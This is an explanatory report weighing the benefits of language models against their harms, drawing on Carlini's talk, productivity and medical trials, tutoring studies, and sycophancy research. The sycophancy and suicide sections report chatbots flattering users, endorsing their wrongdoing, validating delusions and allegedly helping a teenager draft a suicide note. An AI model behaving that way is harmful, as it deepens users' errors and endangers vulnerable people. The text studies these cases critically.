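# Whether AI does more harm than good, and whether it is right to build AI that could cause a catastrophe

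## The two questions and the ideas needed to answer them

Large language models are computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, hold a conversation or produce code. The best known is ChatGPT, which the company OpenAI released in November 2022. People disagree about whether these programs do society more harm than good. Some of the people who run and work at the companies that build them believe that a more powerful successor could kill or disempower a large part of humanity, but they are still building it. People also disagree about whether they are right to do so.

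Nicholas Carlini took up both disagreements in a keynote in Montreal in October 2025. Carlini is a computer-security researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and he was speaking to other language-model researchers at a conference of over a thousand people. *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), from CNTR, a Brown University centre for responsible technology whose members attended, gives the talk's title as "Are the harms and risks of LLMs worth it?" Carlini published an extended written version, *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), in November. He says he does not know whether they are. He works on the models because he thinks there is a good chance they will prove very valuable, and he thinks that people in his position have a responsibility to find a better answer than his.

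Carlini says that he stands to gain financially if language models succeed, that he believes he would resign if he thought the harms outweighed the benefits, and that he speaks for himself and not for Anthropic. The remark about resigning matters as much as the one about money, because people who conclude that the work does more harm than good tend to leave such companies or never join them. Doubters are therefore underrepresented among the people who work there, which makes an admission of ignorance from one of them more informative than an endorsement would have been.

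Carlini's main comparison is with a coal-fired power station and the people who gather at its gate. Families who live nearby complain about ash and soot. Other protesters, who usually live far away, warn of what burning coal will do to the climate over the coming decades. A group of counter-protesters wants the electricity and does not care about either harm. Carlini sees the neighbours and the climate campaigners as natural allies, because the soot does not make the warming any less real. He wants the same alliance between people who study what chatbots do to users now and people who fear what later systems may do. That alliance has been slow to form. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whom he quotes, describe safety researchers' scenarios as fake. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned in their book *AI Snake Oil* that existential risk should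 not "detract" from immediate harms, though Kapoor has since said publicly that he regrets the word.

Carlini also borrows a grid from *AI Snake Oil*, which sorts uses of AI by whether they work and whether they do harm. Spelling correction works and is harmless, while software meant to recognise criminals from their faces does harm because it does not work. Carlini focuses on harms that arise because language models do work. Better engineering may increase these harms, since a model that finds more software flaws is more useful to both programmers and attackers. One of his examples, a coding assistant that deletes a company's live database, is a malfunction, but his list still leaves out much of the damage that faulty systems cause, so it is not a full account of AI's harms.

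### Four combinations of answers

AI differs from coal in one respect. Burning coal releases soot and carbon dioxide together, whereas a chatbot can answer a question today without causing a catastrophe. The danger comes from a more capable system that nobody has built yet. Developers could therefore keep the existing models without building more capable ones, so either verdict on the existing models is consistent with either answer about whether developers may go further.

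| Today's models | Building more capable ones | A case in which both would hold |
|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | Defensible | Chatbots save people time at little cost to anyone else, and developers can show that the next system will stay under control. |
| More good than harm | Indefensible | Chatbots help patients and programmers, while the next system has a real chance of killing most people. |
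| More harm than good | Defensible | Chatbots feed fraud and dependence, while the next systems cure those faults and carry no serious danger of catastrophe. |
| More harm than good | Indefensible | Chatbots feed fraud and dependence, and their successors would add a serious chance of catastrophe. |

Arguments about AI often go wrong by weighing the benefits relevant to one question against the harms relevant to the other. Carlini observes that the people who train these models justify them by pointing to extreme outcomes. His example is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hopes in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI will eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan. Those hopes bear on whether to build future systems, not on how much good chatbots have done so far. It is just as easy to make this mistake with harms. A lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after months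 of conversation with ChatGPT is evidence about a model already in use, but it does not show how likely a later one is to escape human control. Carlini also argues that anyone who finds the dangers fanciful should look just as hard at the promised benefits. This is fair, because the cures and the catastrophes both require machines far more capable than the ones he was writing about.

How much the question about future systems matters depends on how far the technology will go. Carlini writes that if progress were about to stop, he would advise researchers to ignore the speculative dangers, since the models of 2025 posed no existential risk. If models were two years away from doing any task that a person can do, the long-term dangers would deserve much more of researchers' attention. He could not tell which would happen. Earlier in 2025, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's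 blog, he had written that he would not be surprised if models surpassed human experts at most economically useful thinking within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways. The record since then favours continued progress. In September 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach*, by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026), reported that one of the company's internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years.

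The two questions are logically independent but linked through funding. Friar says that revenue from growing use funds the next round of research and infrastructure. Someone who pays for a useful and harmless chatbot is therefore also helping to pay for its successor, which may or may not be harmless.

### Language models, agents and their makers

A language model starts as a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. The connections between the units have adjustable strengths, called weights. The network receives a passage of text and predicts what comes next. When it is wrong, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely, and this is repeated over a vast body of writing. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, and how they work is still poorly understood, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare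 and colleagues, 2026), which over a hundred experts produced with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries. Developers then refine the model with further training and let it use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Much of the recent improvement has come from these later stages.

An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to act in the world with limited human oversight. For example, an agent can open a browser and buy the tickets for a trip, rather than just write out an itinerary as a chatbot would. Agents already do much of the work of building the next models. Friar reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour.

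Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field in late 2026. Meta, xAI (which makes Grok) and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, compete with them. The group is small partly because of cost. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

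AI has a very large number of users, though nobody knows exactly how many. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT in late September 2026, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. More than 100 million of them pay, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, in which the Chinese outlet DoNews relayed a Bloomberg story in December. The 1.2 billion figure may overstate the number of people, because OpenAI counts separate accounts and, for visitors who do not log in, browser cookies. Its researchers acknowledged in 2025 that this method could count one person several times, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. An outside estimate from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which measures all the apps in the same way, gives some support for this scale. Its figures for May 2026, reproduced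 by The News in Data, show roughly 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Google's Gemini and about 245 million for Claude. Many people use more than one of these, so the three numbers cannot be added together.

Use is also spreading beyond rich, English-speaking countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, and that, relative to July 2023 levels, use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia. That growth started from a low base, and Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that while over half the population used AI in some countries, probably under 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

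Small effects add up at this scale. If 1.2 billion people use a chatbot each week and it seriously harms one in a million of them, it harms 1,200 people a week. If it is worth ten cents a week to each user, it provides about $6 billion in value a year. A few terrible cases, or many mildly satisfied customers, are therefore weak evidence about the overall effect.

### Measuring harm against benefit

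Net harm is the total harm a technology causes minus its total benefit, both compared with what would have happened without it. The course of events without it is the counterfactual baseline. If H₁ and B₁ stand for the harms and benefits in the world as it is, and H₀ and B₀ for those in the baseline, then

net harm = (H₁ − H₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

Some invented figures show how the baseline changes the result. Suppose that in one year scammers who use language models take $10 billion from their victims, and that they would have taken $8 billion with older methods. The models are then responsible for $2 billion of harm. Suppose that people also get $50 billion worth of help from chatbots, and that search engines and colleagues would have supplied $45 billion of it. The models then add $5 billion of benefit. Net harm is 2 − 5, or minus $3 billion, which is a modest net benefit. Subtracting the raw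 totals would instead give a net benefit of $40 billion.

The right baseline depends on whose choice is being judged. Society's choice should be compared with a world without language models, and a single company's with a world in which that company does not build them but its competitors do. In that second world, most of the fraudsters would use another firm's model. The same fraud can therefore count heavily against the technology but hardly at all against one developer, so the two judgements need separate arguments.

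Users' satisfaction cannot settle whether AI does more harm than good either, because AI has externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who had no part in the choice that produced them. Carlini gives the example of electricity, which makes up under a tenth of a data centre's cost by most of the reports he has seen. The owner can therefore afford to bid well above the market rate, which raises bills for nearby households, including those where nobody has ever used a chatbot. Externalities can also be good. For example, a patient benefits when a model helps a doctor reach the right diagnosis, even though the patient did not choose to use the model.

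### How a catastrophe could happen

People who build and study these systems describe three routes to disaster. In misuse, someone deliberately uses a model to do great harm, for instance by following its instructions to make a virus that could cause a pandemic. In loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In concentration of power, whoever controls the leading models uses them to dominate everyone else, for example by shaping what hundreds of millions of people read or by watching a whole population without the staff this used to require.

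The three risks are supported by different kinds of evidence. On misuse, Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities, though they were improving in relevant ones. Their assessment drew on research published before December 2025, so this conclusion covers models that are now a year old. Carlini's examples of concentrated power, such as a chatbot that repeats its owner's political opinions, are real but fall well short of a catastrophe, which would require a hold on power that others could not break.

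Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Carlini illustrates misalignment with the chess program Stockfish, which does not literally want anything but in every position picks moves that lead towards winning. A misaligned model could work towards a harmful goal just as consistently. Aligning models would reduce the danger of losing control of them. It would do little against misuse or concentration of power, because a model that faithfully carries out its user's intentions will do so for a murderer or a dictator too, unless its developer has limited whom it obeys.

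A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of many millions of deaths or lasting loss of human control. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover. Most existential scenarios involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Carlini disagrees with most of the book, but he asks its critics for scientific reasons and notes that the models of 2025 would have seemed like science fiction five or ten years earlier. Others who take the danger seriously give it a probability well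 short of certainty, and much of the dispute is over what a developer may do given such a probability.

AI researchers divide their work into capabilities research, which aims to make models able to do more, and safety research, which aims to make them less likely to cause harm. Carlini looked quickly through the papers at the Montreal conference and judged that about 80% were about making language models better. About 20% had something to do with safety if he counted very generously, and around 10% if he did not. The split at the 2024 conference was similar. His two safety figures differ because the boundary between safety and capabilities research is hard to draw. For example, Carlini measures how well models can automate break-ins to computer systems. Defenders need this information, but a developer who wanted a more capable hacking tool could use the same test to track progress.

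## What current language models are measured to do for people

AI's benefits are easier to measure than its harms because researchers can test for them in randomised trials. They randomly assign people to use the AI or go without it, and the group without it shows roughly what would have happened otherwise. These trials work well for narrow questions, such as whether programmers finished their tasks sooner, but researchers can seldom tell from them whether anyone else was better off as a result.

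### Customer service and programming

The best-known early evidence comes from customer support. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support agents during the staged introduction of a chat assistant, comparing agents who had it with those still waiting for it. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, newer and less-skilled agents benefited most, while the most experienced benefited little.

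*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment on how such a tool affected customers of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave about half of 5,940 recently hired customer-service agents an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter, about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem within three days as often as before, so the assistant made the service slightly quicker and more pleasant without solving more problems. Agents who had previously earned the best ratings got lower ratings and more repeat contacts, possibly because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats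 at once. Two of the paper's six authors work for Alibaba, though a company would have little reason to publicize these results.

Trials disagree about whether AI speeds up programmers. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Google ran that trial itself, using its own tools. A year later, METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI models can do, got the opposite result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. AI was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task, and the programmers took 19% longer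 when it was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Results from sixteen people working on code they knew well are a poor guide to programmers in general, and the tools they used date from early 2025. The gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times matters more, because many claims about AI and productivity rest on users' own estimates.

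METR tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 newcomers. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well) run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the newcomers. METR considers these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, particularly after METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed also held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The absence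 of these programmers and tasks probably hid much of AI's benefit.

Programmers who work faster with AI may also produce things that nobody much needs. Between February and April 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more *valuable* their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's explanation is that people take on tasks that AI has made quick. For example, a researcher might save many hours building an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needed. The value estimates may also be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could inspect public work from two of the seven people with the most extreme answers, and it judged that both had overstated their gains.

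The results of all these trials go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, in hours of skilled human work. That length was about one hour in March 2025, when the first METR trial was under way, and reached 27 hours for the best public models by November 2026. Given this increase, it would be surprising if programmers were still slower with AI.

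Evidence from inside the AI companies also suggests a large effect, but outsiders cannot fully check it. Epoch AI, a research group, found that among 41 contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the share of working days that produced at least 12 hours' worth of estimated engineering effort rose from 7.3% in the last quarter of 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calls this suggestive because it had no comparison group working without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, this may be the largest productivity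 gain on record from language models, but its immediate result is more capable models. Whether that is a benefit depends on this report's second question, whether it is right to build AI that could cause a catastrophe.

### Productivity across the economy

If AI were making large numbers of people more productive, national statistics should eventually show more output per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in December, puts American productivity growth outside farming at an annualised 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since 2020. Mutikani (2026) notes in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that quarterly figures are volatile. The first estimate for that quarter was 3.6%. Growth over the whole year was 2.4%, revised up from the figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity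 up 2.1 percent*.

Since late 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. The release attributes none of the growth to AI. According to Mutikani, economists and policymakers expect heavy spending on AI to raise productivity, but an expectation doesn't show that it has. An effect of a few tenths of a percentage point could easily be present in these numbers undetected, because we can't observe how the American economy would have grown without chatbots.

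Workers have received only part of the gain (Marketplace, *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up*, 2026). Hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation over the same year, and the share of output that goes to workers fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. That share was falling long before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the only cause. Profits still count towards the total benefit, since they go to somebody, but workers whose output has risen faster than their pay have less reason to be impressed by that total. The statistics also miss most of what people gain from using a free or cheap chatbot at home, which economists have to estimate in other ways.

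### Medical advice in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. They train for three years and often have no senior colleague to consult. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built AI Consult to help them. During a visit, the tool uses a language model to check the officer's notes and alerts the officer to possible problems.

OpenAI, which supplied the model, partnered with Penda on a first study in 2025, covering nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to a Devex article that urges caution about such results. The study's paper, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), projects that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. These figures count clinicians' mistakes, and many patients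 recover despite a mistake.

In the randomised trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better with AI Consult. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because clinics' patients were split so unevenly between the groups. One clinic, for example, had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other.

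The trial therefore did not settle whether AI Consult made patients healthier. The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and the model cost four cents per patient. If that estimate is right, avoiding each failure cost about $8 in model use, which would be a bargain for almost any health system.

Officers with the tool did write better notes, and reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, refers to improvements of this kind. Decisions about antibiotics, high blood pressure and malnutrition did not improve, possibly because officers often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert and judged about 92% of its outputs safe and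 appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. There was also little room for improvement, since about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure.

Two-week averages can miss rare cases that matter a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says she would normally have missed it and credits AI Consult. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, and the child may need surgery. A 14-day trial would probably not have detected that child's benefit. It could also have missed a slow harm from the 4% of serious alerts that the experts considered unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

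### Tutoring and test scores

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent trials in education, with 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics courses. Lecturers designed their own AI tools, such as coaches that ask questions before giving answers, and classes were randomly assigned to get the tools at once or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 63% of it.

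The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be slight or very large. The lecturers also had technical support from the research team and carefully redesigned their teaching. The waiting classes did not get an equally careful redesign without AI, so some of the gain may come from the lecturers' effort rather than the language model.

Most students use an ordinary chatbot that no teacher has adapted. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or similar tools. That group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. No one could use AI during either test. Students who had the chatbot explain things kept their gains,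 while the few who mainly had it write for them did not. Everyone had the same time limit, but a student at home who finishes sooner with AI can stop studying. Other trials have found that chatbots without safeguards lower later exam scores.

In schools, the main difficulty has been getting pupils to use an AI tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy with the tutor one click away, while the comparison group had its usual remedial lessons. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, for about $15 per pupil. Practice on Khan Academy without AI appears to produce a similar gain, so the language model may have added almost nothing. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but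 the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan prefers a different figure from the same paper, 0.14 standard deviations, which is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. Khan founded the charity, which had no part in designing or running the trial. His figure is a fair estimate of what the programme does for pupils who stay in it, but a school deciding whether to buy it needs the average effect on everyone assigned to it.

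Younger children used AI even less. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of a reading platform in which nearly half of the pupils left to use it independently never did, and the rest averaged between two and five minutes a week.

Other results are weaker evidence than they first appear. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 standard deviations for British pupils who revised for science exams with an AI tutor, compared with pupils who revised as usual. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 31% did not take the last one, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the AI group, which could have skewed the result in either direction. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports only marginally significant gains on a delayed mathematics test, mainly on material the students had already practised.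 In a Taiwanese trial that The Hechinger Report covered, both groups had the same chatbot tutor, but a separate algorithm, which is not a language model, chose the next exercise for one group. Any difference between the groups is therefore evidence for that algorithm.

AI can also help teachers. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which assists human tutors. Among pupils whose tutors had it, 66% passed a short test at the end of the lesson, compared with 62% of other pupils. The gain was nine percentage points for pupils of lower-rated tutors. As in customer support, AI helped the least skilled workers most. The trial did not test whether pupils did better in end-of-year exams.

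### Scientific results

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in about six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year. There is no control group, but mathematicians had failed to solve many of these problems for decades, so they probably would not have solved them in the same months without AI. The benefit so far is mostly knowledge. Some of it may prove practical, such as the new algorithm for linear programming, a method that companies use to plan routes and schedules, which Sophie Huiberts discusses in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). However, an algorithm with a better theoretical guarantee is not necessarily faster on the problems companies have.

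OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests, according to the news site UA.News. This is an early step towards a drug, and most candidates that get that far never reach a patient.

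Google DeepMind's weather model makes three-day hurricane forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, the news agency AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The extra day gives people more time to evacuate, including those who have never used a chatbot. However, the weather model is not a language model. Its forecasts are a good argument for AI in general, but they cannot offset the harms of chatbots, because forecasters could have had the model even if nobody had built chatbots.

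## How language models harm the people who use them

Evidence about the most serious harms to users comes mostly from lawsuits and the companies' own statistics, because researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal people at random to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. This evidence is harder to interpret than the trials of AI's benefits. Researchers have run trials on milder harms, such as bad advice after a quarrel or a lower exam mark, and some of these trials help to explain the serious cases.

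### Training on users' approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them, whether or not they are right. It comes partly from the later stages of training, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. People often like being told they are right, so the more weight a developer gives to users' approval, the more agreeable the model is likely to become.

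In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

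Other models have also been sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers forum members had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

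These figures probably exaggerate the difference between a chatbot and the friend a user might otherwise have asked. In a 2025 preprint of the same paper, Cheng and colleagues say the human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. Strangers on Reddit are probably blunter than a friend, who may also take the user's side.

### How flattering advice changes people

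Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one willing to disagree. People who had talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imaginary quarrels. However, the researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, so the results do not show whether people actually apologised less.

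In one of the experiments with imaginary quarrels, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The label did not significantly change how much flattery swayed them. A flattering friend can apparently do the same harm, so the extra harm from chatbots depends on how much more often they flatter than people do and how often people consult them.

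It is less clear why flattery has this effect. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so users might forget it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with 1,099 people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. A single sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This counts against the explanation but is compatible with Cheng's results, since people can feel surer of themselves without thinking worse of anyone else.

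Users also prefer the flattery. In the preprint, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick their chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

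### Loneliness and dependence

A user who keeps returning to an agreeable chatbot may come to rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues had American adults discuss personal problems with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks. Participants given a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those given a neutral one, but they did not spend less time with other people.

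A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers chose topics on which uncritical agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. But three weeks is short compared with how long many people will use these products.

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made warmer and colder versions of one language model by directly altering its internal activity. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. People wanted the chatbot's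 company more while enjoying it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

This finding also shows a flaw in training models on user approval. Ratings collected after one conversation overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later, so a developer who relies on them will tend to make the model too warm. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, and the average score rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

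Heavy chatbot use is associated with loneliness, but the cause is uncertain. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than those who used it less, even after adjustment for their starting levels. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topic but not the time people spent, so people who had a lonely month may have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Average loneliness fell slightly, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the fall could have been seasonal. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to a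 chatbot for hours.

### Suicide and psychosis

Reliance may be most dangerous for people who are already suicidal or losing touch with reality, because a model that agrees with everyone will also agree with them. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. According to Carlini, his parents' lawsuit alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from doing something that might have led his family to intervene, and offered to help him write a note to them. OpenAI released the sycophantic update two weeks after his death, so it cannot have contributed.

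The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was not careless (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). The same day, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. Weaker safeguards in long conversations matter because the people who depend most on a chatbot are likely to have the longest ones.

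At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the Raines' case and 12 others to proceed together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits filed in San Francisco in October, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the same proceeding. One of them concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week, as Florida had in June. They accuse the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children.

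Several lawsuits concern delusions. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Another suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. It alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause that suit (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The judge considered whether it overlapped too much with the cases in state courts, and did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths. It is much harder to prove that someone would have lived without the chatbot than to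 prove what the chatbot wrote, which transcripts can show.

OpenAI's own figures give some idea of how many people might be at risk. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It put the share showing possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The head counts are therefore roughly

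0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people, and

0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people.

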